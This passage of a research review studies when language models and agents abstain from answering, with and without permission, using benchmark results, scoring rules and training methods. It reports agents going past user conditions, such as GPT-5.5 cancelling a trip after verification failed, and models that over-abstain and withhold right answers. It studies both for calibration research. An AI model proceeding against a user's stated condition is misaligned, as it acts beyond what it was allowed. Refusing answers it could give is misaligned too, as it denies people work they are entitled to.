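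One model that reliably abstains unasked disproves the claim that language models abstain only with permission, but it doesn't show how common such models are or whether the same model would abstain on other kinds of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected most of the nonsense in BullshitBench, but it almost never abstained on Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste's questions about images when the prompt contained only a neutral clause. Anthropic's training may have taught the model to challenge nonsense in text without teaching it to notice when an image lacks the answer.

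### Agents with and without permission to decline

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, such as changing a flight. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. An agent can complete one task in each pair, but the other has one difference that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a contradiction in the request or a tool that fails. To pass the second task, the agent has to avoid any action that would change something, and either tell the user about the problem or ask for clarification.

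Two of the eight kinds of problem involve risky actions. Declining those is closer to a safety refusal than to abstention as this report defines it. The other six mostly involve missing, unclear or conflicting information, or tools that cannot do the job.

On average, the 17 models passed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59% of those they should have declined. The pass rate on tasks they should have declined ranged from 79% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 43% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that completed the first task in a pair was no more likely to decline the second, and if anything slightly less likely.

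These rates may include some abstention that was asked for, because each task had its own system prompt and some requests stated when the agent should not act. One user asked the agent to cancel a trip, but only if it could verify the traveller, and the verification tool then failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tried the tool more than once and stopped. GPT-5.5 tried it five times, got an error each time and cancelled the trip anyway. The user's condition gave the agent an explicit reason to stop, so a lack of permission cannot explain GPT-5.5's failure to do so.

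Agents often continued after the problem had become visible. In the three categories where a tool reveals the problem during the task, 74% of failures came after the evidence had appeared. Sometimes the agent mentioned the problem, as when one told the user that a required word-counting tool was missing, then carried out the later steps anyway. But agents may not always have recognised the importance of the evidence. When a user asked for records that were "both marked resolved and not marked resolved", Gemini 3 Flash searched 35 times and then presented one record of each kind.

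Liu and colleagues then added permission to the system prompts for three models. In the mild clause, they told the agent that if it could not complete the request correctly, or if an important detail was unclear, "you may ask the user a clarifying question or decline instead of proceeding". In the strong clause, they required the agent to check the request and its tools, and not to proceed if any check failed. They wrote the strong clause with the benchmark's categories in mind, so it resembles the detailed policies in earlier experiments.

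Selectivity (*J*) in the table is calculated from the published figures. The last two columns separately measure how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task (*d′*) and how much evidence it needs before it abstains (*c*).

| Model and clause | Correctly declined | Wrongly declined | *J* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 44.0% | 5.4% | 0.39 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mild | 65.5% | 9.9% | 0.56 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
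| Gemini 3 Flash, strong | 75.1% | 11.5% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 43.0% | 7.6% | 0.35 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 58.4% | 14.5% | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strong | 67.0% | 9.5% | 0.58 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 79.0% | 18.8% | 0.60 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 87.7% | 29.1% | 0.59 | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 92.9% | 40.7% | 0.52 | 1.77 | −0.65 |

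These two measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights. Let *H* be the share of tasks an agent declines when it should, and *F* the share it declines when it should not. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

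The agent leans towards acting if *c* is above 0 and towards abstaining if *c* is below 0. If only *c* changes, the agent has become more or less cautious about every task. A change in *d′* means it has become better or worse at telling which tasks to decline.

The mild clause lowered *c* by a similar amount in all three models (0.43 for Gemini, 0.38 for DeepSeek and 0.35 for Claude). How much the clause helped depended on where each model had started. Gemini and DeepSeek had leaned heavily towards acting, so they gained many more correct abstentions than wrong ones. Claude had started near the neutral point, and its wrong abstentions rose by 10 points and its correct ones by 9.

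The training view predicts this, although the other two views describe part of the effect. The mild clause made every model more willing to abstain in general, as the second view predicts. It also led Gemini and DeepSeek to act on judgements they had not been acting on, as the first view predicts. A developer who tested the clause only on Gemini would conclude that permission helps, the opposite of what they would conclude from testing it only on Claude.

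The strong clause also raised *d′* in Gemini and DeepSeek, so it did more than make them cautious. It specified what to check, which probably helped them detect problems they had missed.

Models that are about equally good at telling the tasks apart can also have different defaults. Without either clause, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had *d′* values of 1.78 and 1.73, but *c* was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Claude. GPT-5.5 therefore passed 61% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with Claude's 79%, but it passed more of the tasks it should have completed.

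A default can also change between generations. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, *d′* rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good at detecting when to stop but more biased towards acting. Liu and colleagues say they would expect this from training that rewards action. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, *d′* rose from 1.49 to 2.06 and *c* fell, so the stronger model was better at detecting problems and less biased towards acting.

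Besides training, an agent's default also depends on the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own program to another called OpenClaw, the share of tasks it correctly declined rose from 79% to 92%, although the move also changed the service that ran the model. GPT-5.5's rate barely changed with the same move, going from 61% to 59%. The move raised Claude's rate more than the mild clause did, which brought it to 88%.

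## Whether permitted abstentions fall on the right questions and follow the stakes

The first two views differ on which answers a model withholds once it may abstain. Under the first view, most of the withheld answers should be wrong, while under the second the model should withhold right and wrong answers at similar rates.

A second test is whether the model abstains more when the prompt raises the penalty for errors. It should if it decides based on its chance of being right, but if it only reacts to the offer to abstain, its abstention rate should stay about the same.

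### The answering rule

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability *p* of being right is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three times as much relative to abstaining as a right answer gains.

The same comparison works for a whole test. If accuracy means accuracy on the answered questions, then

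average score = coverage × accuracy + (1 − coverage) × *t*

score above always abstaining = coverage × (accuracy − *t*)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 of them right, an accuracy of 75%. At a threshold of 0.5, it scores 0.15 points per question higher than a model that always abstains. At 0.75 the two tie, and at 0.9 it scores 0.09 lower.

Moon points out that a model can benefit from this rule only if it treats abstaining as an available reply, has a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. A sentence permitting abstention may meet only the first condition.

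### Four frontier models told the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt for SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0, they instructed the model never to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, as they should. Stating the rule also improved scores at a threshold of 0.5, which the table shows in its equivalent form: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

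| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

But the models did not adjust enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains, which means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second. Gemini 3 Pro could have reached 75% by withholding a modest number of likely errors, since without the rule it answered nearly every question and got about 72% of its answers right.

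The models did not use all the available information about their errors. Scores improved at all three thresholds that allowed abstention when the researchers also had the models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, so disagreement revealed errors that the models had not withheld on their own.

The same study also shows that unasked abstention can be selective. Given only the question, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, then without permission it withheld about 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, a selectivity (*J*) of about 0.46.

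### Small open models told they may reply "I abstain"

Moon tested the same rule on the twelve small models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters and cover three training stages in each of four open model families. The prompts stated the rule at different thresholds, with and without the line that allows "I abstain" as a reply.

The table shows abstention rates on 500 trivia questions. The first two models are final versions from the main set of twelve, and the last two are larger models that Moon tested separately.

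| Model | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, *t* = 0.5 | Line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Average of the twelve | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

The line had a very large effect with or without the rule, but the threshold had almost none. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the penalty for a wrong answer from one to nine times the reward for a right one, yet abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

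Other changes in wording affected the abstention rate more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35% abstention and another to 10%.

Average rates can hide inconsistency on individual questions, so Moon also checked each question across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. A model that estimates a 70% chance of being right should answer at 0.5 and abstain at the other four. Whatever its estimate, it should never abstain at one threshold and then answer at a higher one, where the penalty for an error is larger. Without the added line, models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, with individual models ranging from 1.4% to 40.1%.

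A model that applied the threshold to a fixed estimate would not make these reversals. A model that makes them could still be reasoning about the stakes, since reading a different threshold could change its estimate. A model can also pass this check by always abstaining. With the line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, largely because the models rarely answered.

Flat abstention could be correct if a model's confidence were below 50% on almost all its answers. OLMo 3 7B behaved as if this were the case, abstaining on nearly all the questions at every threshold. When it had to answer the questions on which its confidence seemed to be below 50%, it got 32% of them right. Abstaining on all of these questions was better than answering all of them, but it also discarded many right answers.

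At a threshold of 0.5 with the added line, the twelve models answered only 7% of the questions on average but got 82% of those right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer every question. These figures give a *J* of about 0.10, which looks close to random, but with so few answers *J* could not have exceeded about 0.15. The line made the models far too cautious, though they still chose fairly well which questions to answer.

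Results from moving the decision outside the model support this reading. In a new chat, Moon asked each model whether its own forced answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert its reply into an estimated chance of being right. Giving only the answers with an estimate above 50% raised coverage to 46%, with 71% of those answers right and a *J* of about 0.44. At equal coverage, the outside threshold was not clearly better at choosing which answers to give, so it helped mostly by allowing more answers.

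The outside threshold can also fail. When Moon set it using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining.

Poor estimates of their own accuracy do not fully explain why the models ignored the threshold. On 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The twelve models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some of them relied partly on their own opinion of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test does not fully isolate how they used the threshold.

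Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better on this scale, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But, as the table shows, their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points between the two thresholds. These models could partly apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt, but hardly did so when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

The experiments tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, so they do not contradict the stronger response of the four frontier models. With the added line, average abstention was already 93% at the lower threshold and could not rise much further. That does not explain the flat rates in models such as Phi-4, which abstained on only 38% of the questions.

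Two earlier studies that Moon summarises suggest that larger models have a milder version of the same problem. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in a way that maximised their score. The models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. *RiskEval* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty changed, and that scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence.

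### Plain permission and the answers it removes

Zong and colleagues studied which answers models withhold when permitted to abstain by making them answer in a second pass. They asked three models factual questions from PopQA, many about obscure subjects. One prompt contained only the question, and another asked the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. A third, called I-CALM, asked the model to state its confidence, announced payoffs and listed five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

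| Model and prompt | Coverage | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29% | 87.7% | 53.2% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70% | 47.0% | 16.4% | 0.31 |
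| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 50.1% | 12.1% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, question only | 96% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 0.49 |

Plain permission worked reasonably well for Gemini, which withheld wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones. For GPT-5 mini, it removed most errors but also about half of the right answers. Llama stopped answering almost entirely, as the second view would predict.

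With the I-CALM prompt, Llama had the highest *J* in the table, so it could distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. It collapsed under plain permission because that prompt pushed it so far towards abstaining that this ability could make no difference.

GPT-5 mini's default rate of abstention also varies widely. It answered 97% of PopQA questions without permission to abstain, but only 37% of SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' test. SimpleQA is harder for it, and the two studies may have used different settings.

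A still weaker form of permission had a much smaller effect. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small study, tested nine open models on 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. One prompt only specified the answer format, and the other also told the model it could leave the answer blank if it did not know. Adding this permission turned 17.4% of wrong answers and 9.5% of right ones into blanks or expressions of doubt.

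That difference corresponds to a *J* of about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.12, so permitted abstentions were only slightly selective. The difference was largest in Llama 405B and Qwen 72B, which were the most accurate models to begin with, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no evidence of selectivity.

### What stated confidence and payoffs add

Zong and colleagues removed parts of I-CALM one at a time to test which ones matter for GPT-5 mini. Removing the request for a stated confidence lowered coverage from 56% to 25% and *J* from 0.44 to 0.30. Having to give its confidence as a number seems to keep the model from abstaining whenever it has any doubt.

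Removing the payoffs instead raised coverage, to 76%, but *J* still fell, to 0.33. Without the principles, coverage was 68% and *J* was 0.38. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles to a prompt that already had payoffs and stated confidence improved *J* more than adding a reward for abstaining did.

The payoffs were 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.4, or when *p* is above 70%. Only about 64% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave with the full prompt were right, so it would have scored more under the announced payoffs by always abstaining. It fell short in the same way as the four frontier models.

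The researchers also tried extreme payoffs, without the five principles. The second column, calculated from these payoffs, shows the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 10.0% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 5.8% |
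| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 9.4% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never | 77.6% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 mini withheld slightly fewer wrong answers when the penalty for them was multiplied by 100, although that increase should have stopped it from giving any answer it was not almost certain of. Kim and Jung also found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered. A larger reward for abstaining had a clear effect, but a model following the payoffs would have abstained on every question, since the 40 points for abstaining were far more than it could earn by answering.

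Moon's threshold is also a reward for abstaining, but raising it changed almost nothing. Moon suggests that the models may respond to whether abstaining earns a reward, and much less to the reward's size. The different results may also reflect the range of rewards tested, since Moon never raised the reward above the value of a right answer, while the largest reward here was 40 times that value.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

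*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides good evidence that these models use their confidence, despite their indifference to stakes. Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and first made GPT-4o answer every one. They measured its confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose.

They then added abstaining as a fifth option. Every question had a correct answer, but they warned in the prompt that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

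GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on. When its confidence was 10 points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. The researchers measured confidence before they offered the option to abstain, so the offer could not have created the pattern.

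To test whether confidence affects abstention rather than only predicting it, the researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions, using the average difference between its activations when it was more and less confident. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it.

The intervention may have changed more than confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added also reflects some of the model's tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstention option, and a rise in that probability is nearly the same as abstaining more.

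Even if confidence drives abstention, a model may still abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a difference (*J*) of only about 0.10. This estimate is reasonable because GPT-4o's top choice stayed the same on 82% of the questions.

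Gemma shows how both findings can be true, because it acted on its confidence even though that confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right (AUROC 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). As the intervention lowered coverage from 93% to 33.5%, accuracy on answered questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. About half of the additional answers it withheld would have been right.

Abstention also depended on how confident each model said it was when the researchers asked. In all four models in the main analysis, this stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond what the probabilities predicted, although it was worse than the probabilities at identifying right answers.

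When the prompt set a confidence threshold, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike Moon's small models, but it abstained far too often. When its confidence in an answer was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the best guess should have at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the 10% threshold would never abstain.

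These results apply to models that abstain often enough to analyse. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, even when given the option to abstain and the warning.

### Removing the right answer

More recent models still differ greatly in how they use an option to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Every question had four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the four. In the other, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

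| Model | Abstention, right answer present | Abstention, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Abstention differed between models by up to 63 points. Two of OpenAI's models almost never abstained, while a third abstained most of the time. This is more consistent with training setting the default than with a general response to permission.

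A small increase does not mean that the abstentions were random. A model can detect that the right answer is missing only if it can work out the answer. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is on the list, but abstaining is reasonable when a model can't work out the answer, whether or not the answer is listed.

Astra seems to have done this. From the published figures, when a right answer was available, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, compared with about 59% for Sonnet 5 and 58% for 5.6 Sol. Its abstentions may have removed mostly wrong answers, even though it scored low on detecting when no right answer was available. The study did not rerun the questions with abstention disallowed, so the number of right answers Astra withheld is unknown.

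However, lack of knowledge cannot explain all of the results. If 5.6 Sol guessed evenly among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, its 58% accuracy implies that it knew the answers to about 44% of the questions. It could have noticed that the right answer was missing on those questions, but it abstained on only 2%. Astra answered 37% of the questions when the right answer was present, and removing that answer raised its abstention by 11 points, less than a third of that 37%. It mostly chose a wrong option instead, as GPT-5.2 did in Guo and colleagues' medical test.

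Some of the questions may also be faulty, because language models wrote and checked them without review by Arctic researchers. An option marked wrong might be defensible. The test used one prompt and 194 questions, so it is better evidence of large differences between models than of any one model's exact rate.

### Availability, threshold and selectivity

Permission could change whether the model treats abstaining as an available reply, how sure it has to be before it answers, and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. *J* depends on both of the last two, so a change in *J* doesn't show which of them changed. Liu and colleagues measured the two separately in agents, using *d′* for how well abstention separates wrong answers from right ones and *c* for a lean towards answering (above 0) or abstaining (below 0).

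The table applies both measures to the experiments that provide enough figures. Two rows pool several models, so their values are approximate.

| Permission | Wrong withheld | Right withheld | *J* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, may leave a blank | 17% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, option to abstain and warning | 63% | 53% | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Twelve small models, "I abstain" line, *t* = 0.5 | 98% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
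| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 47% | 16% | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 88% | 53% | 0.35 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

The first three rows have almost the same *J* for different reasons. GPT-4o was only slightly biased towards abstaining, but it barely distinguished the answers it should withhold from the rest. The twelve small models made this distinction almost as well as Gemini did, but they were so biased towards abstaining that they withheld nearly every answer.

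Permission mainly changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained. With only the question, the model separated its answers fairly well (*d′* was about 0.9) but almost never abstained (*c* was 2.1). Plain permission raised *d′* only to 1.1 but lowered *c* to −0.6. If *d′* had stayed at 0.9, moving *c* to the neutral point would have raised *J* from 0.04 to about 0.34, close to the 0.35 that plain permission achieved. The starting *d′* is less certain than the later one because it is based on the few questions on which the model abstained without permission.

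In this case, permission let the model abstain and sharply lowered how much doubt it needed to do so, but hardly improved its judgement. That supports the first view's claim that the judgement exists beforehand. It also supports part of the second view, because the wording of the permission largely determines how many right answers are lost along with the wrong ones, and stating the penalty for an error does little to correct this. I-CALM shows that a prompt can do somewhat better if it also asks for the model's confidence. Asking for it raised GPT-5 mini's *d′* to 1.2 and brought *c* back to 0.3, so the model recovered most of the right answers that plain permission had removed.

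## Whether honesty training carries over to prompts that do not mention abstaining

Permission to abstain helps only users who think to include it in their prompts. Developers can also train a model to abstain, which could change its replies to everyone, depending on what it learns. If every training prompt permits abstention, the model might learn to abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer, or only when the prompt also permits it.

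### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Honesty training in 2023 and 2024 mostly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the replies it should give. Researchers asked the model questions with known answers, then trained it to repeat the answers it got right and to say "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong.

R-Tuning (2024) is the best-known of these methods. *ConfQA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adding a question that asks whether the model is sure of its answer. The model learns to end its reply with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether its answer was right. The researchers ask the same question in testing and discard answers marked as unsure. The original R-Tuning therefore shows whether a model can admit doubt when asked, but not whether it would do so unasked.

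Training of this kind can also make a model abstain in other subjects, on problems it could previously solve. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong. The training questions were factual, but the resulting model also abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 2.4% of them, compared with 83.0% before the training.

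### Rewards for abstaining

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so it beats abstaining when

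*p* > (1 + *r*)/2

Pan and colleagues (2026) derive in *TIAR* that when the reward for abstaining, *r*, is 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the probability of being correct is above 50%. The threshold is 25% when *r* = −0.5 and 75% when *r* = 0.5. If abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, whether that is 0 or −1, guessing always has the higher expected reward, as it does on most tests.

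Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, with a binary reward that gives −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The abstention rates are 100% minus the rates of right and wrong answers.

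| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL reduced wrong answers by about 33 per 100 questions and right answers by only one. On GSM8K, the model abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, so it did not simply learn to abstain on unfamiliar subjects.

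The binary reward produced the most correct answers but eliminated abstention, even though the published test prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Training can therefore stop a model from abstaining even when the prompt permits it. A similar incentive may have reduced unprompted abstention in the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

Both versions of the reward were used with GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. If a group contains two wrong answers and an abstention, the binary reward gives all three −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. Under TruthRL the abstention earns 0, which is above the group's average of −0.67, so training makes abstention more likely. If the other two answers are right, the average is 0.67 and training makes abstention less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage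 abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

TruthRL may not have given the model better judgement about its own errors. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with withholding the original model's least certain answers, with both methods answering the same number of questions. They measured certainty by sampling several answers and checking whether their meanings agreed. Across three small models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for withholding the least certain answers.

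For Qwen2.5 7B on one set of trivia questions, these figures imply that TruthRL withheld 59% of the original model's wrong answers and 6% of its right ones. Its selectivity (*J*) was about 0.53, compared with about 0.54 for the outside check. TruthRL still made fewer errors because training had also improved its answers. The similar selectivity fits the view that much of the judgement exists before anyone trains the model to express it.

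The reward's threshold also controls the model less precisely than the formula suggests. Wei and colleagues tested Llama on CRAG with retrieved web pages, and raising *r*, the reward for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased abstention from 15% to 24% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues made the same changes without retrieved pages, and the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama answered fewer questions when abstaining was penalized than when it was rewarded.

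Training can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which groups of replies containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate early training and push the model towards abstaining. Once the model abstains in every reply to a question, all the replies earn the same reward, so it can't learn from the differences between them. According to Moon's summary, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can collapse into always abstaining. Zhang and colleagues report the paper's explanation, which is that the reward and the penalty meant to keep the model close to its starting behaviour both stop providing a signal.

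Pan and colleagues try to avoid a fixed threshold by basing the reward for abstaining on how often the model answers each question correctly. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempted answer was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. According to Zhang and colleagues, Che and colleagues' explanation implies that such changes may not fully prevent collapse.

### What the training prompts permit

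These results come almost entirely from prompts that permit abstention. The table compares the prompts for four methods.

| Method | Permission during training | Permission during testing |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, original form | Asks if the model is sure | Asks if the model is sure |
| TruthRL | Probably the same as in testing | "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'" |
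| ConfQA | "Answer only if you are confident" | With and without that sentence |
| Moon's threshold training | Only with a scoring rule that allows abstention | With and without such a rule |

Zhang and colleagues also told their TruthRL models in the prompt that they could say "I don't know", while the prompt for models without abstention training only asked for an answer. This is a reasonable way to test what each method was designed to do, but it can't show how the abstention-trained models would respond to a user who just asks a question.

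Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess 5 of the others correctly. One policy is to abstain whenever the model doesn't know. Another is to abstain only when it doesn't know and the prompt permits abstention. The policies give these results:

| Policy and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain when ignorant, permission given | 60 | 0 | 40 |
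| Abstain when ignorant, no permission | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Abstain when invited, permission given | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Abstain when invited, no permission | 65 | 35 | 0 |

A test that always permits abstention will give equal scores to a policy of abstaining whenever unsure and a policy of abstaining only when permitted. If every training prompt also permits abstention, both policies earn the same reward on every question, so the reward favours neither. The model's earlier behaviour, and any other training on prompts that don't mention abstaining, then influence which policy it learns. If that other training rewards only right answers, it will favour abstaining only when permitted.

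### Removing the sentence that invites abstention

*ConfQA* tests carry-over directly. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 3,000 simple questions about facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The model learned to give the correct answer if it had answered correctly before, and otherwise to say it was unsure. The training prompts included the sentence "Answer only if you are confident", and the researchers then tested the model with and without it.

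| Questions | Abstention without the sentence, before → after training | Abstention with the sentence, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 22.0% → 33.5% | 26.8% → 63.3% |
| IMDb (films) | 34.2% → 42.0% | 36.2% → 63.3% |
| SimpleQA | 44.1% → 55.8% | 48.0% → 93.1% |
| CRAG | 15.6% → 19.6% | 22.3% → 56.2% |

Training raised abstention by an average of 36 percentage points when the test prompt included the sentence permitting abstention and 9 points when it didn't, so about a quarter of the effect carried over. Before training, the sentence had made little difference, so the model seems to have learned mostly to treat it as a signal to abstain.

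Training removed wrong answers more selectively when the prompt did not mention abstaining. It removed about three wrong answers for every right one (6.2 and 2.1 per 100 questions), compared with less than two to one when the prompt did mention abstaining (22.2 and 13.4). On CRAG, when the prompt mentioned abstaining, the trained model lost 18 right answers per 100 questions and avoided only 16 wrong ones. A user who minds losing a right answer as much as getting a wrong one would have been slightly better off with the untrained model.

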